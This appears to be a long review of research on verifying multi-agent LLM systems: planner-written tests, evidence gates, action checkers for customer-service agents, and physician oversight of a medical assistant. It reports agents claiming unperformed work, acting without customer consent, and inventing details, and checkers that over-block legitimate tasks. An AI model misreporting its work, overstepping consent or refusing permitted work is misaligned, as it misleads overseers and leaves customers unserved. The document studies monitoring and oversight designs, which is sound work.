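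The one-pass version was meant to measure the contribution of replanning, which appears to add 9.2 points on Olympiads and 9.5 on BigCodeBench-Hard. The one-pass version's 32-point lead over the unchecked plan on GSM8K does not isolate the value of the tests. According to the paper's appendix, this version passes failed results to the next step without retrying, so its tests could not have changed the answers. The lead would then have to come from something else, such as clearer subtasks or the named values that replace raw text between steps. But the general checker also reached 82.0% on GSM8K in one pass, which is hard to explain if its verdicts had no effect, so these runs may have included some retries.

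The tests also passed many wrong answers. On Olympiads, 58.8% of tasks ended with a wrong answer, and 55.4% of all tasks ended with a wrong answer that the tests had passed. On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP wrongly passed fewer tasks than the general checker (23.0% compared with 71.6%) but wrongly failed more (21.6% compared with none).

The planner wrote mostly code tests for programming and mostly plain-language tests for MultiHopRAG. On MultiHopRAG, VeriMAP wrongly passed slightly more answers than the general checker did (21.2% compared with 18.8%). It was also much less accurate there with stronger planners, scoring 55.8% compared with 65.8% when OpenAI's o3 wrote the plans, and 64.6% compared with 79.0% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. Claude Sonnet 4 working alone reached 84.4%. The case for planner-written tests is therefore strongest where code can do the checking. In a refund pipeline, code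 can check details such as dates, amounts and approvals, but not the tone or completeness of a reply.

### Three inspected writing steps

*Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?* (Osuji, Timoney and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a few simple facts into a short text, a job very close to the synthesiser's but simpler. One worker orders the facts, another groups them into sentences and paragraphs, and a third writes the prose. After each step, checkers either accept the result or explain what to change, and a worker gets at most three tries. Checkers assess the finished prose separately for grammar, flow and faithfulness to the facts.

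Every part of the pipeline uses GPT-4.1, as does the baseline, which writes the text from a single prompt with five examples. Three of the researchers rated 100 texts from each system without knowing which system had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the pipeline scored 6.98 for leaving nothing out and 6.97 for adding nothing, while the single prompt scored 6.97 and 6.98. Neither difference was significant, and the single prompt did slightly better on most automatic measures of similarity to human texts.

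The scores were so close to 7 that the test could hardly have shown an improvement. The texts covered at most seven facts, and GPT-4.1 may have seen the public dataset in training. An older three-step pipeline scored only 6.39 for leaving nothing out. It used smaller trained models for the first two steps and GPT-4 for the last, and the later steps could not recover a fact lost in an earlier one. But the older system also used different models, and the study doesn't show that the inspections caused the difference in scores.

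### Claims that need a record

A worker can also report work it never did. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, proposes counting a research agent's claim only if software can retrieve a record of the run behind it. Before the run, an approval gate checks that the agent has specified a run identifier, the files it will produce and the results it will measure, with no placeholders. After the run, a verification gate queries MLflow, a program that logs machine-learning experiments. The gate confirms that the run exists and finished, that the files are there and, if the plan requires it, that the results fall within a stated range.

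Chen gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight tasks, such as training a small image model, and ran each task once under three arrangements. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks but had a valid record for none, although its prompts told it to criticise its own work. With only the verification gate, Chen counts two unsupported claims. With both gates, there were no unsupported claims, because seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. The full system took 26 minutes, compared with 24 without gates.

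The count of two unsupported claims with one gate is misleading. In Chen's description of those tasks, the verification gate rejected both claims, but only after the runs had finished. Chen defines an unsupported claim as one that the system marks as verified without evidence, so this count should also be zero. The approval gate helped by catching the faulty plans before any computing time was wasted. The result without gates is also less striking than it looks, because the agent was not required to log its runs there, so a missing record doesn't prove that it did no work.

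Eight tasks are too few to show much, even if every count is right. Zero failures in eight is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, and a difference between two failures and none could easily be chance (p = 0.47 by Fisher's exact test). One run per task may not be enough either, because the agent may save its files on one attempt and not on the next. Chen argues that one run is enough because a record either exists or doesn't, but that only makes the check repeatable.

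The rule also suits claims about computer runs better than claims that need interpretation. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) tested a pipeline that checks research hypotheses against published papers. One agent looks for support, another looks for objections and a third decides the status of each claim. Every claim marked as supported must include a word-for-word excerpt from a paper. On 40 hypotheses, the hallucination rate was 21.7%, compared with 25.9% for a single model that criticised its own work, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.61). The reported standard errors are consistent with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 12. The result gives no good reason to expect fewer hallucinations from the pipeline, though it doesn't show that the pipeline is useless.

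### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

People who argue for a central checker often cite two figures from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025): independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and agents with a coordinator only 4.4 times. The study compared five arrangements, all with the same tools and a matched computing budget, across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft.

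In the independent arrangement, several agents work without contact and the system joins their outputs. In the centralised arrangement, a coordinator assigns the work and cross-checks the results. In a third arrangement, agents debate with one another, and a hybrid combines this debate with a coordinator. The failure ratios below are calculated from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | "Error amplification" | Extra turns |
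|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| Peers in debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |
| Coordinator and peers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |

Banu mistakenly quotes 17.2 and 4.4 as ratios of failure rates. A single agent fails on 53.4% of tasks, so even a system that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.87. The 2026 revision of Kim and colleagues' paper describes the large figures as "trace-level" estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. It gives separate ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3 for failures on the tasks themselves, slightly higher than the averages in the table imply.

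Even the new definition is hard to reconcile with the other results. Independent agents have the highest trace-level figure, yet the paper's error classification records no coordination failures for them, since they don't coordinate. In the regression predicting success from each system's features, error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66).

The coordinator's success rate was still 9.3 points higher than that of independent agents, though the difference may come from dividing the work sensibly as well as from checking it. On average, the coordinator did no better or worse than a single agent, but results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations separately, success rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with the coordinator. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, it fell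 from 56.8% to 28.2%. At the refund desk, agents can look up the carrier's record and the policy separately, but the decision depends on both results.

### What another layer loses and protects

Each layer of workers also condenses what it found, and some findings disappear. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models this loss. Suppose a task involves N findings and passes through k layers, where k = 1 means that one agent reads everything itself. The expected number of findings that reach the final answer is

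C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ).

C is the chance that a single finding survives one round of condensing. The exponent δ measures how quickly that chance falls as the number of competing findings grows, and μ is the chance that a worker understands its assignment. He estimated C at 0.57 and δ at 0.34 from 600 records of research agents at work, and μ at 0.94 from 1,012 annotated runs of multi-agent systems. With these values, each added layer keeps about 54% of the findings that would otherwise have arrived, whatever the size of the task.

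Layers also protect the final writer from false findings. If each item it reads is wrong with probability ε, its context stays free of errors with probability

(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

If each item an agent reads has a 2% chance of being false, an agent that reads 100 findings directly has a 13% chance of reading nothing false, and it would include about 12 of the findings in its answer. With one layer of workers in between, the writer reads ten summaries instead. About six findings reach the answer, but the chance that the writer read nothing false rises to 82%. Weighing the two effects together, He found that two or three layers worked best for typical tasks.

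Both formulas make the idealised assumptions that findings survive independently and that the rates are the same in every layer. The second also treats any false item as a total failure, which He concedes is too harsh. It gives a summary of ten findings the same chance of being wrong as a single finding, which favours extra layers unless something checks the summaries. He estimated C by checking whether an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, so results that the agent rightly ignored count as losses. A pipeline with fixed fields for the delivery date and the refund window should lose those facts much less often.

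### Errors that remain when every input is true

The synthesiser can leave something out even when every check has worked and the structured state is correct. The refund reply might explain that the window has closed without mentioning the warranty or the option to ask a manager. In He's records, agents that received between 5 and 41 search results at once mentioned only about a third of them in the next turn. A coordinator may help with this kind of error. Kim and colleagues found that agents failed to use information they already had in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator and 24.1% when they worked independently. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the facts and options that the reply should contain and look for each of them in the draft. Checking the draft sentence by sentence will not find them, because every sentence present may be true.

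The synthesiser can also join true facts that do not belong together. Suppose a customer bought two pairs of headphones. One pair came 23 days ago and is faulty, and the other came last Thursday and works. "Your headphones came last Thursday and are faulty, so you can have a refund" combines a fact from each order, and checking each fact alone would not catch the error. None of the studies described here counts such errors separately. The nearest evidence is VeriMAP's result on MultiHopRAG, where the questions require combining information from several articles. In that test, 21.2% of tasks ended with a wrong answer that had passed its tests, though those errors may have had other causes. Storing the order number with every fact would make it easier to detect false combinations with ordinary code.

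Another possibility is a conclusion that the facts don't support. From "no approval on file", the synthesiser might write that the manager refused, although nobody has asked the manager. Xu and colleagues give a mathematical example. The task was to find a number x that never solves

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0,

whatever the value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, and the worker concluded that both numbers qualify. But at −2 the numerator is zero as well, and the equation then holds for every a, so only 2 is correct. The general checker had only the previous step's result and accepted the answer. VeriMAP's plan also supplied the result of the first step, and a code test rejected −2.

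Attaching a source to each sentence doesn't prevent this. In Eze's pipeline, every supported claim was meant to come with an exact excerpt, but a separate model estimated the probability that the excerpt implied the claim at only 0.34 on average. Eze notes that the claims often drew broad conclusions from short excerpts and that such models can be too strict with scientific paraphrases. Even so, a genuine quotation next to a claim is weak evidence that the claim follows from it.

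### Why the final draft needs its own check

Checks on the workers finish before the synthesiser writes the final answer, so they can't catch mistakes in it. If these checks reduce each of four workers' error rate from 5% to 1%, all four results are correct 96.1% of the time. If the synthesiser also makes a mistake of its own in 5% of replies, 91.3% of replies are right, and more than half of the errors come from the synthesiser. A final check that led to the repair of 80% of the synthesiser's mistakes would raise the share of correct replies to 95.1%.

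Some published designs describe no check on the final text. In the data-to-text system, a last model can polish the wording after the other steps have passed inspection, but Osuji and colleagues don't mention checking its output. EviBound's gates check the run's records, not the sentences of the report. Chen gives the example of a report that claims 94.3% accuracy when the results file shows 76.2%. If the plan accepted any accuracy above 70%, that run would pass the verification gate, and the report could still contain the false figure.

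For the refund reply, ordinary code can compare every date and amount in the draft with the structured state. A model can then check whether each remaining statement follows from the record and whether the reply includes the options the customer should know about. The model also needs the customer's latest message, because a draft that matches the record may still not answer the customer's question.

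## Customer-service agents: checking actions before they take effect

A company can correct a mistake in a message by sending another, but a mistaken refund has already moved money. Service agents therefore need a check on their actions as well as their words. *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline named after its three roles. The Navigator keeps a structured state, the Operator talks to the customer and proposes actions, and the Director checks any action that would change a record just before it takes effect.

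### How NOD handles an exchange

In one published example, a customer wants to exchange a camera for the highest-resolution waterproof model available at the price he paid. After each message or database lookup, the Navigator rewrites the whole state. The table lists the state's fields, with entries that would fit this request.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Goal and its status | Exchange the camera; ongoing |
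| Active constraints | Waterproof, highest resolution in stock, original price |
| Missing information | Which of two matching cameras the customer wants |
| Key entities | Customer ID, order number, old camera, two candidates |
| Subtasks | Identify customer (completed); find cameras (completed); change order (pending) |
| Current subtask | Ask the customer to choose |
| Conversation summary | Customer wants a better camera and has given his name and postcode |

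The Navigator's prompt instructs it to trust database results, copy identifiers exactly and list anything ambiguous as missing information instead of guessing. The Operator receives this state along with the recent conversation and the company's policy, so unlike the synthesiser in the refund example, it still sees some of the customer's own words.

The shop had two suitable cameras in stock, a black one for $466.75 and a silver one for $481.50. A single model without NOD picked the silver one and changed the order without asking, which broke the rule on confirmation. With NOD, the assistant offered both cameras, and the customer chose the black one. The assistant then asked for final confirmation before changing the order and refunding $35.53. The published transcript doesn't include the Director's verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the state or the Director prevented the mistake.

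The Director reviews calls to seven retail tools and six airline tools, such as those that return an order or cancel a reservation. It gives one of three verdicts. PASS lets the action go ahead. REVISE blocks it and sends feedback to the Navigator, which corrects the state before the Operator tries again. ABORT blocks an action that the Director still considers unsafe after a revision. In the main tests, the Director reviewed between 13% and 34% of turns, depending on the model and the type of service desk.

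The Director checks only actions, so false statements can still reach the customer, as another example shows. A customer exchanged a pair of earbuds for a cheaper pair, so the shop owed him $26.48. The assistant told him that his gift card could not take the full refund because its balance was only $17, although a refund adds money to a card. When the exchange went through, the assistant described it as invalid, asked for confirmation again and warned of a nonexistent $9.48 shortfall. Yang and colleagues present this case as a success because the single model had invented a credit card number and NOD had not.

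### Fewer violations, but more unfinished tasks

Yang and colleagues tested NOD on the retail and airline parts of τ²-Bench, which simulates a service desk. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The benchmark scores a run mainly by whether the database ends in the right state. The Navigator and the Operator used the same model, one of six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the Director was OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

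Across four Qwen3 models, policy violations fell on average from 20.6% to 9.2% of runs in retail and from 31.7% to 10.5% in airline. GPT-5.1 produced these counts by assigning a main cause to each failed run. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 91. Since GPT-5.1 was also the Director, it may have overlooked some of the same violations in both roles. It also labelled only failed runs, so the counts omit any run in which the agent broke a rule but still left the database in the right state.

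The labelling instructions count a blocked action as a safe stop, not a violation. That is reasonable, but the customer's task may remain undone. Subtracting the three reported kinds of failure from all failures leaves safe stops and unclassified cases, which together grew from about 15% to 26% of runs in retail and from 14% to 30% in airline. Task success rose by 12 points in retail and 8.5 points in airline. In airline, where violations fell by 21 points, NOD seems to have prevented many violations by stopping the task rather than completing it correctly.

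The benefit also varied between models. With Qwen3-14B, retail violations fell from 31.9% to 7.0%. With Qwen3-30B, which rarely broke rules on its own, they rose from 2.3% to 4.4%, or from about 8 to 15 of 342 runs.

### Which parts of NOD helped

Yang and colleagues also removed or replaced individual parts. The table shows their results averaged across the four Qwen3 models. "Changes correct" is the share of executed record changes that were right.

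| Version | Retail: tasks completed | Retail: changes correct | Airline: tasks completed | Airline: changes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 41.2% | 77.4% | 35.2% | 82.0% |
| State, no Director | 50.0% | 78.1% | 39.3% | 82.5% |
| State, sometimes rebuilt by GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 79.8% | 39.2% | 84.8% |
| State, GPT-5.1 can order revisions but not abort | 55.2% | 79.8% | 46.5% | 90.1% |
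| Full NOD, same small model as Director | 48.8% | 78.8% | 39.8% | 88.2% |
| Full NOD, GPT-5.1 as Director | 53.4% | 87.4% | 43.7% | 91.5% |

On its own, keeping a structured state raised task success by 8.8 points in retail and 4.2 in airline. This fits the earlier evidence that models lose track of instructions spread over many messages. The gain was largest in the longest third of conversations, where success rose from 29.0% to 38.4% in retail and from 17.6% to 29.4% in airline. In retail, however, the shortest third gained almost as many points. Yang and colleagues grouped tasks by the length of the single model's conversations, and some of those may have been long because the model had already made a mistake.

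The state alone hardly changed the accuracy of record changes. The appendix gives violation rates only for the single model and full NOD, so the state's effect on violations is unknown. Judging by the accuracy figures, the Director probably prevented most of the violations, although an inaccurate change does not always break a policy.

In the third version, GPT-5.1 rebuilt the state at the points where a Director would have ordered a revision, but it did not tell the other models that anything was wrong. On airline tasks, rebuilding the state did not improve task success, while an explicit order to revise, with feedback, added about 7 points. On retail tasks, rebuilding the state added about 3 points and the order to revise added another 2, so explicit criticism had a clear advantage only on airline tasks.

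With a weak Director, the system completed slightly fewer retail tasks than with no Director. In airline tasks, the weak Director raised the accuracy of record changes by about 6 points but hardly affected task success.

With GPT-5.1 in every role, the success rate rose from 60.8% to 69.3% on retail tasks and from 52.0% to 54.0% on airline tasks. The airline gain is about three runs in 150 and could easily be chance. GPT-5.1 working alone completed more retail tasks than NOD with four of the six smaller models, so a company that can afford GPT-5.1 for the whole conversation may not need the smaller ones.

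The size of the gains also depends on the simulated customer. In the main tests, Qwen3-32B played the customer and often replied with a plain "yes". GPT-5.1 tends to repeat earlier conditions when it confirms, so an agent that has lost track of them sees them again. With GPT-5.1 as the customer, the gain from the structured state for Qwen3-14B in retail fell from 7.6 to 3.5 points.

### Stricter checks complete fewer tasks

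Yang and colleagues wrote three versions of the Director's instructions and tested them with Qwen3-14B. The lenient version, which they call "Conservative", passes an action unless it has a clear and serious fault. The strict version blocks an action unless the conversation clearly supports it.

| Director | Retail: changes correct | Retail: tasks completed | Airline: changes correct | Airline: tasks completed |
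|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 83.4% | 50.9% | 93.3% | 42.7% |
| Balanced | 83.6% | 48.3% | 90.7% | 43.3% |
| Strict | 87.7% | 45.3% | 95.7% | 40.0% |

In retail, the lenient Director gave a PASS in 72% of its decisions and the strict one in 28%. As strictness increased, changes became more accurate but task success fell. The pattern was less regular in airline, where the balanced Director had the least accurate changes and the highest task success, although the best and worst success rates differed by only about five runs in 150. In both retail and airline, the strict Director had the most accurate changes and completed the fewest tasks.

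Letting the Director abort runs involved a similar trade-off. With full NOD, retail changes were 7.6 points more accurate than with the version that could only order revisions, but task success was 1.8 points lower. In airline, accuracy was only 1.4 points higher and task success was 2.8 points lower. Aborts also tended to come late. Yang and colleagues report that 94% of the retail runs with an abort, and 71% of those in airline, already contained an incorrect record change, apparently because the Director had let an earlier mistake through.

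### Withholding tools until the customer agrees

Ordinary software can enforce some rules without a Director's judgement. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) applies this approach to an airline's rule that the agent must describe a change and get an explicit yes before making it. At first, the software offers the agent only lookup tools. When the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah", the software adds the tools that change records. It removes them after any other customer message. The model can choose only from the tools on its list, and the software rejects any call to another tool.

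Sikaroudi tested this on 50 airline tasks from the same family of benchmarks. The simulated customers had instructions to resist the first request for confirmation with a reply such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes if the agent asked again.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
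| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the software and the measure use the same definition of a yes. How often the standard agent broke the rule is more informative. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 of them the customer pushed back or confirmed nothing, and in the other two the customer said "go ahead". With cooperative customers, the standard Haiku agent obtained a yes before every change, so a test without pressure would have shown no problem.

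Neither difference in task success was significant (p = 0.17 for Haiku and 0.80 for GPT-4.1). In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent had given up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then added instructions telling the agent to restate the change and keep asking. In the later GPT-4.1 test, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11. The model and the instructions changed at the same time, so the test doesn't show how much the new instructions helped.

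The benchmark missed most of these violations because it scores the final database. In the first Haiku test under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks. The customer had wanted the change, so the database ended up the same as it would have with confirmation. NOD's violation counts also leave out violations in runs that passed, since GPT-5.1 labelled only runs that the benchmark had failed.

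Looking for a word is a crude test of consent, because it would accept "yes, but not that one". Until the customer's next message, a yes also unlocks every tool that changes records, including those for changes the customer has not discussed. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. A button that displayed the exact change and authorised only that change would solve both problems.

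### Rules written as code

Code can also check a proposed change against the database. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four short programs for the airline tasks. Each reads the database and rejects any change that breaks a particular rule, such as the conditions for cancelling a reservation. Task success with GPT-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2 it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

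The cancellation check accounted for nearly all of the benefit and was right all 161 times it blocked an action. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. A refund desk could use the same kind of check to catch a false delivery date. A check written in code applies its rule consistently but can still apply a wrong rule, and the baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks.

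The same approach brought no gain in retail, where success went from 40 to 37 of 64 runs. The retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, so most of the added checks were redundant. But those tools do not enforce the confirmation rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) also put code in front of the retail tools, and 84% of that code's blocks were for missing confirmation.

NOMOS derives its rules from the written policy. A 26-billion-parameter model reads the policy and proposes rules using a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary code then tests whether each rule can work. In a trial without this test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that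 identify customers.

A rule can pass this test and still reverse the policy's meaning. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a rule against requesting payment when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. A company could test a new rule on its own past conversations before using it.

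With the finished rules in place, the share of record changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail tasks. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of handwritten rules. The airline agent made 116 changes, down from 353, but its task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. Retail task success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. Both changes in task success are within the range of chance, although the airline agent became significantly more likely to complete the same task several times in a row.

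The violation rates depend on how strictly one reads the confirmation rule. Yu and colleagues require a new yes for each change. If one yes can cover several changes the agent announced together, the original rates fall to 36.8% in airline and 13.6% in retail. Under the stricter reading, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs without NOMOS contained a violation that the benchmark did not count, usually a second change made after a single yes. Concordat would have allowed many of these changes because it keeps the tools available until the customer writes again.

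Rules in code add little delay, so speed is seldom a reason to use a model instead. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with a model that read the conversation before each record change. Task success was almost the same, but runs with the model took 74% longer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also reports low overhead for rules written in a formal language.

That 2026 paper, which includes tests on τ²-Bench, reports that average runtime changed by less than 7% and the cost of model calls by less than 4%.

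### Rules that depend on the conversation

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that 29 of the 43 rules in τ²-Bench's airline policy depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. For example, a checker that sees only a proposed booking cannot tell whether the customer agreed to it, because the booking can look the same either way.

The PolicyGuard model reads the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation before each record change. If it blocks the change, it sends the agent feedback on what is missing. Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, a set of code checks that have no access to the conversation. The table gives the share of airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts.

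| Agent's model | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard blocked too many legitimate changes, and Claude's success rate on tasks that required a change fell from 50% to 19%. PolicyGuard avoided this drop, although some of its gains for individual models could be due to chance. When Kang and colleagues ran a simpler version of PolicyGuard without access to the conversation, the agent failed in all 104 runs that required a change.

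A checker that runs only before record changes can act too late, even if it reads everything. In telecom support, the agent often has to guide customers through tests on their own phones, and it may skip a step without changing any record. PolicyGuard raised the share of telecom tasks completed in all four attempts only from 19% to 20%. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a later system by the same researchers, checks progress each time the customer writes. It turns the policy into a map of the required steps, and a separate model tracks the agent's position on it and points out the next missing step. Telecom success rose to 61% and airline success rose from 46% to 62%, but retail success rose only from 60% to 61%.

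The map did not help much without the separate model. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, giving the agent the map raised success from 25% to 33%, while the full system reached 68%. On 40 retail tasks, the map alone lowered success from 58% to 35%. Kang and colleagues' results therefore support tracking the procedure outside the agent more than adding instructions to its prompt.

### Copying facts without a model

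Software can also protect the facts these checks depend on. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns logs of industrial work shifts into structured summaries. In the first version, one model call wrote the whole summary. Every output was in the correct file format, but none contained all the required content.

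The developers then went through the summary field by field and asked whether the exact value already existed in the log. For more than half the fields, such as times, record numbers and severity ratings, it did. The new system has four steps:

1. Software copies these values from the log.
2. A model decides where each record belongs and fills in the fields that need interpretation.
3. Software merges the results, always using the copied value if the model has supplied a different one.
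4. A model links the summary's conclusions to the source records.

On 15 artificial logs, the share of summaries with all the required content rose from 0% to 47%. The remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. The developers changed the software to record explicitly that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 73% and then 100%. This score measures whether the content is present, not whether the model's classifications are right. The developers also used the same 15 logs to fix the faults. Copied fields are protected regardless of the score, because the merge never takes their values from the model. Microsoft describes the last step as the least validated.

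NOD leaves both copying and interpretation to a model, the Navigator, which rewrites the entire state at every turn, including order numbers it should only copy. Yang and colleagues list this as a main limitation and are looking into updating the state through tool calls. At the refund desk, software could copy the delivery date from the carrier's record, so that no model could replace it with "last Thursday".

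### Dividing the rules between code and models

The PolicyGuard paper's list of 43 airline rules helps show where code is enough. The table regroups the rules by the information needed to apply them.

| Information needed | Rules | Example | Suitable checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 14 | A booking can have at most five passengers | Code |
| A stored record | 10 | The cabin class cannot change after the customer has taken one of the flights | Code with database access |
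| The conversation | 15 | The agent must ask whether the customer wants insurance | Usually a model |
| The conversation and a stored record | 4 | Insurance must cover the reason for a cancellation | A model for the reason, code for the rest |

Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 rules as ones that a simple check of the proposed action cannot decide. But ten of those need only a stored record, and the cancellation check by Reddy and colleagues shows that code can read such records reliably. Code could therefore handle these ten and the other 14, or 24 rules in total. It could also handle explicit consent if the customer gives it with a button instead of in free text.

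For refunds, code should check the 14-day window, the manager's approval and the refund amount. A model is better suited to judging whether "they crackle on the left side" describes a fault, or whether the customer has withdrawn an earlier request. Where a rule needs both, the model can classify the customer's reason and code can apply the rule to the result. The model may still misclassify the reason, but it cannot waive the deadline because code enforces it.

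Rules about what an agent may promise need a different check. An agent can tell a customer that a refund is on its way without calling any tool, and a gate that runs only before record changes does not check that message.

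## Clinical and live assistants: checks before a message reaches a person

One sentence from a medical assistant can harm a patient, for example by persuading them to stop a drug or stay away from hospital. Google's guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE) therefore checks every reply during the conversation, and a physician must approve any diagnosis or treatment plan before the patient sees it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the system and test it with actors playing patients.

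### Three agents and a physician

All three agents in g-AMIE run on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The dialogue agent interviews the patient in three phases. It takes a general history, asks questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, and then reads its summary of the case back to the patient and asks for corrections. It updates this summary before each reply and bases the reply on the summary, the full transcript and instructions for the current phase.

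In one published consultation, a woman with burning stomach pain used that last step to mention that her vomit had looked as if it contained coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE had not asked about this. A checker comparing the summary with the transcript could not have found the gap, because the fact was in neither.

The guardrail agent screens each reply before the patient sees it. It looks for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, a test or a lifestyle change. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts per turn.

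After the interview, the third agent writes a structured note. It extracts the patient's account and any measurements from the transcript, entering "N/A" where information is missing. It then uses the transcript and these extracts to write an assessment and a plan. Finally, it uses the transcript and the complete note to draft a message to the patient. This agent, the system's synthesiser, always receives the transcript along with the structured record, so the study provides no evidence for withholding the transcript.

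The overseeing physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. She can edit everything except the transcript, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The researchers interviewed ten physicians while designing this screen, and all ten wanted access to the transcript so they could see how the system had reached its conclusions and challenge them.

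### Sixty staged consultations

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with 20 early-career primary care physicians and with a second group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, all working under the same ban on individual advice. They used 60 written scenarios, half of them about conditions that UK guidance does not expect physician assistants to manage alone. The same actor played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each group. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages, and independent physicians rated the results. Neither the reviewers nor the raters knew who had conducted the interview.

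| Result | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Questions about warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Messages approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's decision judged appropriate | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |
| Overall quality rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

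The 1.7-point gap between g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants is a difference of one consultation. Raters judged that advice had definitely been given in none of g-AMIE's consultations, 15% of the physicians', and 5% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. One borderline case was a suggestion that the patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Only one rater judged each consultation, and raters can disagree about what counts as advice. Three medical students who labelled earlier AMIE conversations for advice agreed on 80% of turns.

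The comparison also favours AMIE, because physicians learn to link history-taking to diagnosis and none of the clinicians had training in holding back their conclusions. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that the workflow probably makes clinicians look significantly less capable than they are.

The 90% reflects the combined effect of the guardrail agent and the dialogue agent's own instructions to avoid advice, because Vedadi and colleagues report no consultations without the guardrail. They tested the guardrail separately only as a classifier, and it was right on 95.96% of the turns the students had labelled. At about 13 turns per conversation, that is roughly one mistake in every two conversations. The accuracy figure does not separate missed advice from false alarms, and the team had used the same set of conversations to tune the guardrail's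 prompt.

In staged consultations, researchers can present the same case to three interviewers and score the results against a known diagnosis. They cannot learn from these consultations how often real patients would press for advice, or what would happen to those who followed it.

### What the physicians changed

Reviewing physicians found clinically significant reasons to edit about 40% of the sections they read, across all three groups. In g-AMIE's notes, they changed the plan most often. They added tests and more urgent care, and shortened the text, for example by deleting the reasoning behind a list of diagnoses. They also corrected invented or misremembered details, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the clinicians'. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

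These edits did not reliably help. The independent raters judged that editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. The clinicians' diagnoses tended to improve with editing, perhaps because they were worse to begin with. Editing g-AMIE's plans improved the follow-up advice but worsened the choice of tests.

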